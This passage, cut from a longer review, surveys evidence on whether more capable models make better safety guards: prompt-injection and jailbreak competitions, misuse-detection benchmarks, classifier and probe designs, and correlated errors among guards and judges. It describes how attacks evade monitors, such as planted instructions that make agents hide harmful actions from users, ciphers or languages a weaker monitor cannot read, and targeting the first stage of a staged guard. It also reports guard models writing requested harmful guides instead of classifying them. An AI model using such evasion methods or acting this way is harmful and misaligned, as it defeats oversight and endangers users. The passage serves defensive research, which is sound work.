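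The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. A single attempt made the model break the rules in 20% to 60% of the jobs, depending on the model, and most models broke them in nearly all the jobs within 10 to 100 attempts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the success of the selected attacks with the models' GPQA scores and gives an R² of 0.097. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in attack success.

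Individual models show the same pattern. GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust, while o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capability and very different robustness. The second comparison may overstate o4-mini's robustness, because o4-mini was not in the competition and so faced no attacks written specifically against it. Extra thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust and had almost no effect on o3-mini, a weaker result than in OpenAI's experiments on thinking time.

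*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a later competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 newer models. The attackers planted instructions in material the agent would read, such as an email, a web page or a code file. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take the harmful action and also give the user a final answer that concealed it.

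Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The correlation between attack success and GPQA score was −0.31, which is not statistically significant. With only 13 models, the usual 95% interval for *r* runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with either a large benefit from capability or none.

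Comparisons within and between developers are more informative than the overall correlation. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the attack success rate fell from 1.3% for Haiku, the least capable model, to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. This is consistent with the same safety training working better in more capable models, as some of the controlled experiments suggested. Differences between developers were larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

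Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 successful attacks, which worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was not in the competition, so nobody had tailored these attacks to it. The attacks worked 35% of the time on Kimi K2 with thinking off and 30% with it on. During the live competition, the number of successful attacks on each model kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, even for the most robust models.

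These models date from 2025. Gray Swan now repeats the competition with new scenarios and models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. Repeated rounds could eventually include enough models to distinguish a modest effect of capability from chance.

The UK AI Security Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that developers invest. It tests safeguards with AI companies and has measured how much expert time it takes to defeat them, which is better evidence for this view than a low R². A low R² can't establish it alone, because chance and the choice of attacks also contribute to the unexplained variation. The institute also warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its safeguards do not improve too. For instance, an attacker may write to the model in a language or code that a weaker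 monitor cannot read.

### How far the competition results apply to guards

The competitions tested the agents themselves, not separate guards. A guard should be harder to attack, because its job is narrower and an attacker often sees only whether the request went through. But a guard is still a language model reading hostile text, and instructions in that text can mislead it too.

An agent can obey an instruction that it would have identified as hostile if asked. The attack then succeeds even though the model had the knowledge a guard needs. Agent competitions measure whether models act on what they recognise, so they may understate how much capability improves recognition.

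### General models against specialised guards

The strongest evidence that capability helps a guard comes from Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*. They gave the same prompts to six general frontier models and five specialised products that companies use to screen requests. The general models had no training for the task, only a short instruction to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was benign.

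The BELLS benchmark has 330 harmful, 330 harmless and 330 borderline prompts, along with more than 5,000 disguised ones. Some disguises encode the text or write it backwards, and others wrap it in a story or a role-play. A small number of the disguised prompts come from PAIR, in which one model keeps rewriting a request until it gets past another model.

| Guard | Plain harmful requests caught | Disguised harmful requests caught | False alarms |
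|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87% | 87% | 2% |
| Grok 2 | 84% | 89% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79% | 90% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81% | 83% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76% | 61% | 1% |
| Mistral Large | 87% | 64% | 11% |
| NeMo (specialised) | 86% | 80% | 19% |
| Lakera (specialised) | 67% | 78% | 10% |
| LangKit (specialised) | 24% | 55% | 6% |
| Prompt Guard (specialised) | 5% | 55% | 1% |
| LLM Guard (specialised) | 0% | 80% | 0% |

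The first two columns follow the paper's breakdown by type of harm, which implies that its summary table swaps their headings.

The paper combines the three rates into one score:

BELLS score = ¼ (plain caught) + ¼ (disguised caught) + ½ (1 − false alarms)

All six general models scored higher than all five specialised products. GPT-4 scored 0.93, and the best product, NeMo, scored 0.82. A guard that flags everything or flags nothing scores 0.5.

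The comparison between GPT-4 and NeMo, which is the older GPT-3.5 with an elaborate set of instructions, comes closest to a swap of base models. They caught undisguised harmful requests equally well, but GPT-4 caught more of the disguised ones and raised false alarms on only 1.5% of harmless requests, compared with 18.9% for NeMo. NeMo's instructions were more carefully written, so better instructions cannot explain GPT-4's advantage. This looks like automatic improvement, although OpenAI had also done more safety training by the time it released GPT-4.

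The gap was widest on plain requests. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught many known jailbreaks but almost no harmful requests in ordinary words. Their makers built them to detect attacks rather than harmful subjects, so this test fell outside their intended use. Even so, they appear to have learned to recognise the form of a jailbreak without learning what harm is. They failed on encoded text such as base64, and Mariaccia and colleagues found that specialised guards were poor at separating harmless from harmful requests when both were disguised. The false alarm rates in the table don't show this problem because they cover only plain requests.

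Llama Guard 4, a fairer comparison because Meta built it to recognise harmful content, was given only the plain test. It caught about 63% of the harmful requests, compared with 76% to 87% for the general models. All six general models caught every request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while Llama Guard 4 caught 70%. Llama Guard 4 did better on requests for expert advice, catching 47%, while no general model caught more than 30%. Whether a chatbot may give such advice depends on the particular company's policy, which a model cannot infer from general knowledge.

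Several features of the test favour the general models. GPT-4 helped label the prompts, which may have given it an advantage, although people checked the harmful and borderline ones. The specialised products did not include the strongest guards that AI companies use internally. The disguises were fixed in advance, so nobody searched for prompts that would fool a particular guard. Only 60 of the 4,165 disguised harmful prompts came from PAIR, the one method in which an attacker learns from failure, and the general models handled those prompts worst.

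A small guard can still outperform a more capable model when the task is narrow. *Fence* (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters to detect prompt injections as the operators of one application defined them. It classified 95% of 581 user queries correctly, compared with 78% for GPT-5.2. Approving every query would have been correct 80% of the time, and the small model scored the same before training. GPT-5.2 did not obviously lack the intelligence for the task, but the small model had seen examples of what this application counted as an attack.

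### Models that answer requests they call harmful

Mariaccia and colleagues also tested whether the general models refused requests that the same models had classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of them, and Mistral Large answered more than half. The models' ability to identify harmful requests did not reliably lead them to refuse when they were acting as assistants.

Developers can therefore improve a system inexpensively by sending the request to the same model a second time, asking only whether it is harmful, and blocking it if the answer is yes. A more capable model makes this check better without new training, but developers still have to build the check. It also fails to catch requests that the model wrongly considers harmless.

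Young found that two specialised guards, Nemotron-Safety-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, sometimes wrote the disinformation or social engineering guide that a prompt requested instead of classifying the prompt. Both apparently reverted to acting as assistants.

### Which safety tests follow capability

The split between recognising harm and behaving safely appears in a much wider set of tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

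They first combined each model's scores on a dozen capability benchmarks into a single number, for 26 chat models in total. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. This number captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by it and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

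| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Logical inference on deliberately tricky sentences | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with altered words or sentences | 0.66 |
| GCG | Resisting jailbreaks with a computed string of tokens | −0.28 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −0.31 |
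| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks that a model wrote | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and by that standard ETHICS and TruthfulQA were in effect capability tests. ETHICS tests whether a model can identify wrongdoing, an ability that a guard model needs. But the more capable models were also more sycophantic and no better at resisting jailbreaks.

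Tests at both ends of this table are called "robustness" tests. People wrote the ANLI examples, and algorithms generated the AdvGLUE ones, to fool the models of the time. The examples haven't changed since, so they fool later models less. The unaltered versions of the AdvGLUE tasks correlated with capability at 0.62, almost the same as the altered versions, so the attacks had stopped measuring anything separate.

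Ren and colleagues contrast such static tests with dynamic attacks, and the difference is clearest in their results for image classifiers. On a fixed collection of difficult photographs, the correlation between robustness and ordinary accuracy was 0.98. When an algorithm computed a new attack against each classifier, the correlation was −0.42. The language results are less clear because the jailbreaks were also fixed texts that attackers had developed on other models. Some weak models may also have looked robust because they could not follow a complicated jailbreak or produce the harmful answer.

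All these correlations describe 2024 models and their training. If developers all adopt a safety method that works better in larger models, jailbreak resistance will start to rise with capability. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the correlations again as training methods change.

### Newer comparisons of safety tests

Later work supports the general picture but makes any single correlation less trustworthy. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models differently, so a study's result may depend on which benchmark it uses. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report for a new model, behaved more like a measure of reasoning than like other measures of bias. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily agents use dangerous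 capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability.

The most useful newer study for guards compares judging with acting. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on several agent-safety benchmarks. R-Judge gives a model the record of an agent's actions and asks whether they were unsafe, which is a monitor's job. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows planted instructions, and AgentHarm whether it carries out harmful tasks for a user. The published scores of the 18 models that completed all three give these rank correlations with GPQA:

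| Task | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|
| Judging records of agents' actions (R-Judge, balanced accuracy) | 0.57 |
| Resisting planted instructions (InjecAgent) | 0.29 |
| Not carrying out harmful tasks (AgentHarm) | 0.12 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of unsafe and harmless records that a model judged correctly. In the paper's own analysis of 20 models, balanced accuracy had an even higher correlation with MMLU, the test of general knowledge, at 0.71. Most of this correlation came from more capable models catching more of the unsafe records. They were not clearly better at avoiding false alarms, since the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU.

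Eighteen models are too few to establish the exact order of these tasks. Correlations from small samples can be misleading. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm with 18 models, but −0.64 with seven. The smaller sample seemed to show a trade-off, in which models that cleared more of the harmless records were more willing to do harmful tasks. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 would show a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

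### Understanding harm and resisting attack

The results are compatible because the tests measure different abilities. BELLS, ETHICS and R-Judge mainly test whether a model understands what it reads, and more capable models did better on them, as the simplest argument for automatic improvement predicts. When people attacked agents, models of similar capability differed widely in how well they resisted, and the differences seem to depend more on how developers trained the models than on capability.

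An upgrade to a more capable base model should therefore help most against careless users, old jailbreaks and simple disguises. It may also make a skilled attacker work harder, as the Claude family's results suggest, but these comparisons give no reason to expect a large or reliable gain. BELLS did not let people attack GPT-4 as a guard, and the competitions let people attack agents but did not test how well a separate guard would have recognised the attacks. So evidence on guards under sustained attack has to come mainly from safeguards that companies have deployed.

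## The record of safeguards in deployed systems

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The attacks reliably extracted forbidden answers that were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. But the time experts needed to find such an attack had risen sharply for some systems.

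### Hours of expert work

The institute timed its experts as they searched for a universal jailbreak that would make a system answer questions about misusing biology. They needed 10 minutes for one leading system, because a publicly known attack still worked on it. For another, released six months later, they had to develop a new attack, which took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The institute does not name the two systems. If they came from different companies, part of the gap reflects a difference between developers rather than progress over time.

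The institute credits the improvement to work on safeguards, including better safety training, monitors that check conversations as they happen and faster repair of reported jailbreaks. The best evidence that the newer model's greater capability was not the sole cause comes from Davies (2025), *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the institute's red team. On a single model, the experts needed about 5 hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. General capability cannot explain this thirtyfold difference within one model, whose developer had put most of its defensive work into biology. Effort may not explain the whole gap either. Strict safeguards get in the way of fewer people when a topic has few harmless uses, and the institute notes that such topics are easier to defend.

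Safeguards vary almost as much between companies as between topics. Davies reports that some recent models took about 30 minutes to break and others about 5 hours. When Davies entered the field, people thought smarter models might understand the situation well enough to refuse. Davies has seen no evidence that this is the main cause of the gains, and cites the public competition in which capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in attack success.

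The results from 2026 each cover a single system. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes what was probably the same test, in which experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-turn requests to agents. In Davies's example, getting past the model's safeguards on topics outside biology took only 10 minutes. The much longer time here suggests that defences have spread to cybersecurity, at least at OpenAI.

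Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric", and it can either understate or overstate how hard a system is to attack. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without certain guardrails and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some defences so that the testers could attack the others separately. An outsider without this help would probably need longer. But hours of human work matter less once a program can search for jailbreaks, and in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anyone who finds a jailbreak can also share it, and other people can then use it without expertise until the company fixes the weakness.

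None of this applies to models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the refusal training and switch off any guard, however good it is.

### How Anthropic's classifiers work

The institute's figures are for whole systems, so they reflect both the guarded model's training and the guards. Anthropic has published more detail about the guards themselves. Its Constitutional Classifiers are named after a constitution, a written set of rules listing which kinds of content are allowed and restricted.

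Claude models write harmful and harmless training examples that follow these rules. The developers then convert the examples into other languages, ciphers and the formats of known jailbreaks, and fine-tune classifiers on them. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, describes an early training set of about 70,000 prompts. Half were requests for information about building biological weapons, and the other half were harmless.

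The first version, from 2025, used one classifier to read the user's request and a second to read the answer as the model wrote it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it raised the cost of running the model by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Later testing showed that disguised content could get past both classifiers. Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker, and two of them cut Claude Opus 4's GPQA score from 74% to 32% and 49%. The difference worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

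The team therefore rebuilt the old system as a baseline and developed three successors. People competed for rewards by trying to make each system answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack produced answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

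| System | Base model of the main classifier | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Compute (old system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A small classifier first, then a larger one | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
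| A probe first, then probe and classifier together | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last system is the version Anthropic presented in January 2026. Nobody in the competition found an attack on it that got answers to all eight questions, in an estimated 1,736 hours. Testers found four such attacks on the rebuilt old system, after an average of 27 hours each by their own account, and one on the second system, after 100 hours.

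These counts are small. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and there is about a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. The three newer systems together give somewhat better evidence, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. That is less than half the old rate, and chance alone would produce an improvement that large about one time in twenty. Whether anyone finds a complete jailbreak also depends on the attackers. Nobody in the competition found one for the third system either, but more expert attackers outside it did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

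The paper compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the original version's 0.38%. But the rebuilt version of the old design had a rate of 0.073%, so most of the drop happened before the team changed the design. Different thresholds or traffic could explain that earlier drop. The final system also refused slightly more than the two before it. Nearly all of these refusals were probably false alarms.

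### What the newer base model contributed

The table partly shows what came from capability and what came from design, because the systems did not all change in the same ways.

The second system used the same main classifier as the first, with the same base model and training, but let it keep reading past the request as the guarded model answered. The rate of vulnerabilities fell by half. If that fall is real, it came mostly from letting the classifier read the answer along with the request. Scale may have helped a little, because Haiku 3.5 replaced a smaller model that had read the answers, which raised compute by 50%. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4, but the researchers think this hardly matters because the classifiers largely determine the system's robustness.

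The team then upgraded from Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5 and added a small first-stage classifier. The rate of vulnerabilities barely changed, from 0.00885 to 0.00878 per thousand attempts, though the newer model might have made up for a weakness in the first-stage classifier. The visible improvement was in compute use. The updated main classifier needed only a third as much compute as its predecessor, thanks to a more efficient architecture and better engineering around it.

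The last step kept Haiku 4.5 and cut compute by another factor of eight. A short calculation shows where the saving came from. If every exchange goes through a first stage and only a fraction *f* goes on to the second, the average compute per exchange is

*c*₁ + *f* · *c*₂

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the compute for each stage. In the third system, the first classifier needed about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With *c*₂ = 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. A probe needs almost no compute, and the final system's probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055, or one eighth.

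So the one upgrade to a newer base model made the guard much less expensive to run but not measurably more robust. A developer can spend such savings on a larger classifier, for instance, but has to decide to do so.

### Probes and small classifiers

The compute a safeguard uses matters because it has to check everything. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. To look for cheaper alternatives, they trained classifiers of five sizes from one model family on the same data. They compared these with probes and with a copy of the largest model in which they retrained only the final layer. They measured accuracy across false alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, giving most of the weight to the low rates.

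The largest classifier performed best. Retraining one layer of the guarded model used an estimated 4% of that model's compute and did about as well as a separate classifier that used 25%. The better probes performed between classifiers that used 2% and 9%, and one of these probes used about 0.1%. The compute figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture secret. The type of probe also mattered a lot. One that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier, because averaging dilutes a short dangerous passage in a long text.

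This is evidence that detection improves automatically. The researchers suspect that retraining one layer worked so well on unfamiliar attacks because the larger model beneath it had learned representations that generalise better. However, the attacks in the test were written to beat other classifiers, and nobody attacked the new ones directly.

The later paper by Cunningham and colleagues narrowed the gap between probes and text classifiers through better training. A conversation's label covers the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training tells the probe that the opening is harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so it learns to score the opening at 50%. The team instead weighted the error at each token *t* by

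*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ/*τ*)

where *z*ₜ is the probe's smoothed score at that token, the sum runs over all scored tokens in the exchange, and *τ* controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest scores. Tokens that the probe considers harmless now count for very little, so it can wait until the danger appears. In a harmless exchange, one confident false alarm gets most of the weight, and training corrects it strongly. This suits a guard that stops an answer at the first flag.

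The probe, trained this way on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, missed about 1.4% of the successful attacks in a set of roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges. It beat the smallest text classifier and almost matched the one built from Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. In the team's example using Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

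The probe did about equally well whether the original pipeline or a more capable classifier, built from Claude Sonnet 4, labeled its training examples. Using more than a quarter of the training data didn't help either.

Probes seem most valuable in combination with a text classifier. A probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier together missed fewer attacks than either alone or two text classifiers together, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifiers' scores. The researchers chose the best weighting on the test data, which slightly overstates the benefit of the combination, but equal weights did almost as well. *Activation Monitoring* also reports that probes and text classifiers make uncorrelated errors, and finds probes competitive on accuracy and harder to fool. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* is less favourable, describing probes as less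 accurate than a full model when used alone. Probes differ so much in design that both papers could be right. Google has also developed probes for its Gemini models, so the approach is not limited to Anthropic. One risk is that an input that distorts the guarded model's activations may also mislead the probe.

Arranging guards in stages introduces another weakness. The second guard checks only the exchanges that the first one flags, so an attacker needs to get past only the first. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a small loss of quality in the first guard could give attackers a large advantage. A more capable second guard reduces false alarms but can't catch attacks that the first one misses. A developer can lower the first guard's threshold so that more exchanges reach the second, but this takes more compute.

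### What developers reported in 2026

Anthropic's summer releases show how a company adjusts its safeguards when its model becomes more dangerous. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced one model in two forms on June 9. Fable 5, for the public, had classifiers that passed requests on sensitive topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, for selected organisations, lacked some of these safeguards. In Anthropic's tests of cyber skills, the classifiers caught enough requests that Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scored far higher.

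Anthropic set the new classifiers to be strict and expected them to trigger in less than 5% of sessions. It acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and planned to reduce false alarms after the launch. The 5% figure is not comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that the January system refused, because a session can contain many requests and the new classifiers also covered cybersecurity, where much legitimate work looks like an attack.

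AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* recounts that, within days, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak that the model's strict safeguards had not prevented. The model returned worldwide on July 1. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had built a defence against a known attack, and Fable 5 itself had not become more capable in those three weeks. The 99% figure applies only to that attack.

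*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The cut could have come from a more accurate classifier or from a narrower rule about what to block, and the 85% figure alone is not enough to tell which.

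The September system card for Fable 5.1, however, says that Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" because the new model was better at cyber tasks, and accepted that the classifiers would keep blocking some harmless uses. A miss does more harm when the guarded model is more capable, so the safeguards had to become stricter just to keep the risk acceptable. The classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch but were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the same division, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on the public version only.

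OpenAI also combines several layers: the guarded model refuses requests, classifiers check the traffic, and further systems look for misuse afterwards. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers and covered more of the universal jailbreaks that its automated attackers had found. For the next model, GPT-6 Astra, it concentrated on the guarded model itself. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share it did not refuse fell almost fivefold.

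Astra was also more capable, so the gain could in principle be automatic. OpenAI attributes it to new training techniques for robustness and to repeated rounds of attacking the model and fixing the weaknesses found. Some of its tests check that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work, and a model should do well on those once its developers have worked on them. Greater strictness seems unlikely to explain the whole gain, since OpenAI reports that Astra handled unsafe requests better and also refused fewer harmless ones.

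These companies all report on their own products, using their own tests and definitions. Anthropic's "critical severity" and OpenAI's set of jailbreaks have no common scale, and a company has little reason to publish a test that its new model fails.

### The same attacks on four companies' models

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four flagship models against the same attacks in July 2026. They work with FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation that has also tested Anthropic's classifiers for the company. The team collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks and combined them, first at random and then with guidance from experts. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas covering weapons of mass harm and cyberattacks.

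| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 guided by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The cost varied more than a hundredfold across developers' flagship models. Differences in capability are unlikely to explain a gap that large. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) credits the two strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences, and stresses that every weakness the team found has a known fix that another company already uses.

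A comparison of two Grok releases by Timm and colleagues supports the same conclusion. With expert guidance, the team found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found about as many or more in the newer model, and random combinations broke it more often overall. If a general gain in capability had made the model more robust, it should have helped in more than one area. The pattern looks more like the result of targeted work on biology, though the team did not see how either model was trained.

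A score of zero in this test means only that a model withstood recombined versions of known techniques. The team deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, though these are among the most powerful. GPT-5.5 also scored zero, although the UK institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak in its cyber safeguards that spring. OpenAI may have fixed that weakness before the test. The team tested Fable 5 about two weeks after Anthropic added the classifier that allowed it to return to the market.

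## Statistical studies of errors that models share

The best-defended systems surround a model with several guards, so that one can catch what another misses. This works only to the extent that the guards fail on different items. Similarly, a judge helps only where it does not share the guarded model's false beliefs. Several studies have measured how much language models' errors overlap and whether the overlap grows with capability. These studies mostly used benchmark questions with known answers, not harmful requests, so they provide only indirect evidence about guards.

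### How often two guards miss the same item

Suppose two guards check the same harmful items. Let *E*₁ be 1 when the first guard misses an item and 0 when it catches it, and define *E*₂ in the same way for the second guard. The averages of *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The product *E*₁*E*₂ is 1 only when both guards miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. Subtracting *p*₁*p*₂ from that average gives the covariance, and dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the error correlation *ρ*. A quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the joint miss rate is

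FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) · √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies pairs of models and uses the term false agreement (FA) for cases where both accept the same false claim. Chance alone would produce an overlap of *p*₁*p*₂, and the rest comes from correlation.

Two guards that each miss 5% of harmful items jointly miss 0.25% if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they jointly miss about 1.7%, almost seven times as much. Suppose a developer then replaces one of them with a more capable guard that misses only 3%, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the remaining guard's. The joint miss rate rises to about 2.4%, even though the new guard is better on its own. The replacement would lower the joint miss rate only if the new correlation were below about 0.41.

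If either guard can block an item, adding a second guard never lets more harm through, because the joint miss rate cannot exceed the lower of the two individual rates. The second guard does add false alarms, but it adds fewer when the guards' errors are correlated, because both then flag many of the same harmless items.

If two guards have the same miss rate *p* and their misses have correlation *ρ*, each guard misses a share *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*) of the items that the other misses. For accurate guards, this share is close to *ρ*. At a correlation of 0.3, a second guard therefore catches at most 70% of the first guard's misses, however accurate both become.

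### Similar mistakes in more capable models

The best-known evidence that models' errors become more correlated as capability grows comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They needed a measure of similarity that did not simply increase with accuracy, since accurate models often agree by chance.

Their measure, CAPA, starts from the probabilities that each model assigns to the options of a multiple-choice question. For each question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for every option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, *c*ₒ. It equals the probability that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. For questions with *n* options, the agreement expected by chance is

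*c*ₑ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*n* − 1)

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option. CAPA then has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

CAPA = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

For example, if two models each assign an average probability of 80% to the correct one of four options, chance agreement is 65.3%. An observed agreement of 72% then gives a CAPA of about 0.19. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. CAPA counts two models that choose different wrong answers as disagreeing, while simpler measures of shared error ignore this difference.

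Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two collections of hard questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend appeared in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

One possible explanation is that capable models get only the hardest questions wrong, and that hard questions produce similar mistakes. To test this, the researchers grouped the questions by difficulty and calculated the average similarity for each group. Similarity was nearly constant, with a slight rise for the hardest questions, so they concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend. A weakness of the test is that they measured difficulty by how many of the same models answered correctly, so a question can count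 as hard because the models share a false belief about it.

Fine-tuning seems to contribute. The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar training examples. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the similarity between Falcon3 and Llama 3.1 was 0.04 before this training and 0.17 after it. A version of Falcon3 with a different network design, Mamba, had a similarity of only 0.07 with the instruction-trained Llama. Goel and colleagues doubt that new designs will do much to make models differ, but these few comparisons do not rule this out.

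The same paper tested whether similarity between models affects how they judge each other. Nine judges decided whether written answers from up to 39 models were correct, without seeing a reference answer. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%. Every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Self-preference therefore extends to other models that make similar mistakes. In two model families, the correlation between similarity and score was weaker for larger judges. It fell from 0.60 for Qwen2.5 7B to 0.42 for Qwen2.5 72B, so capability seems to reduce this bias without removing it.

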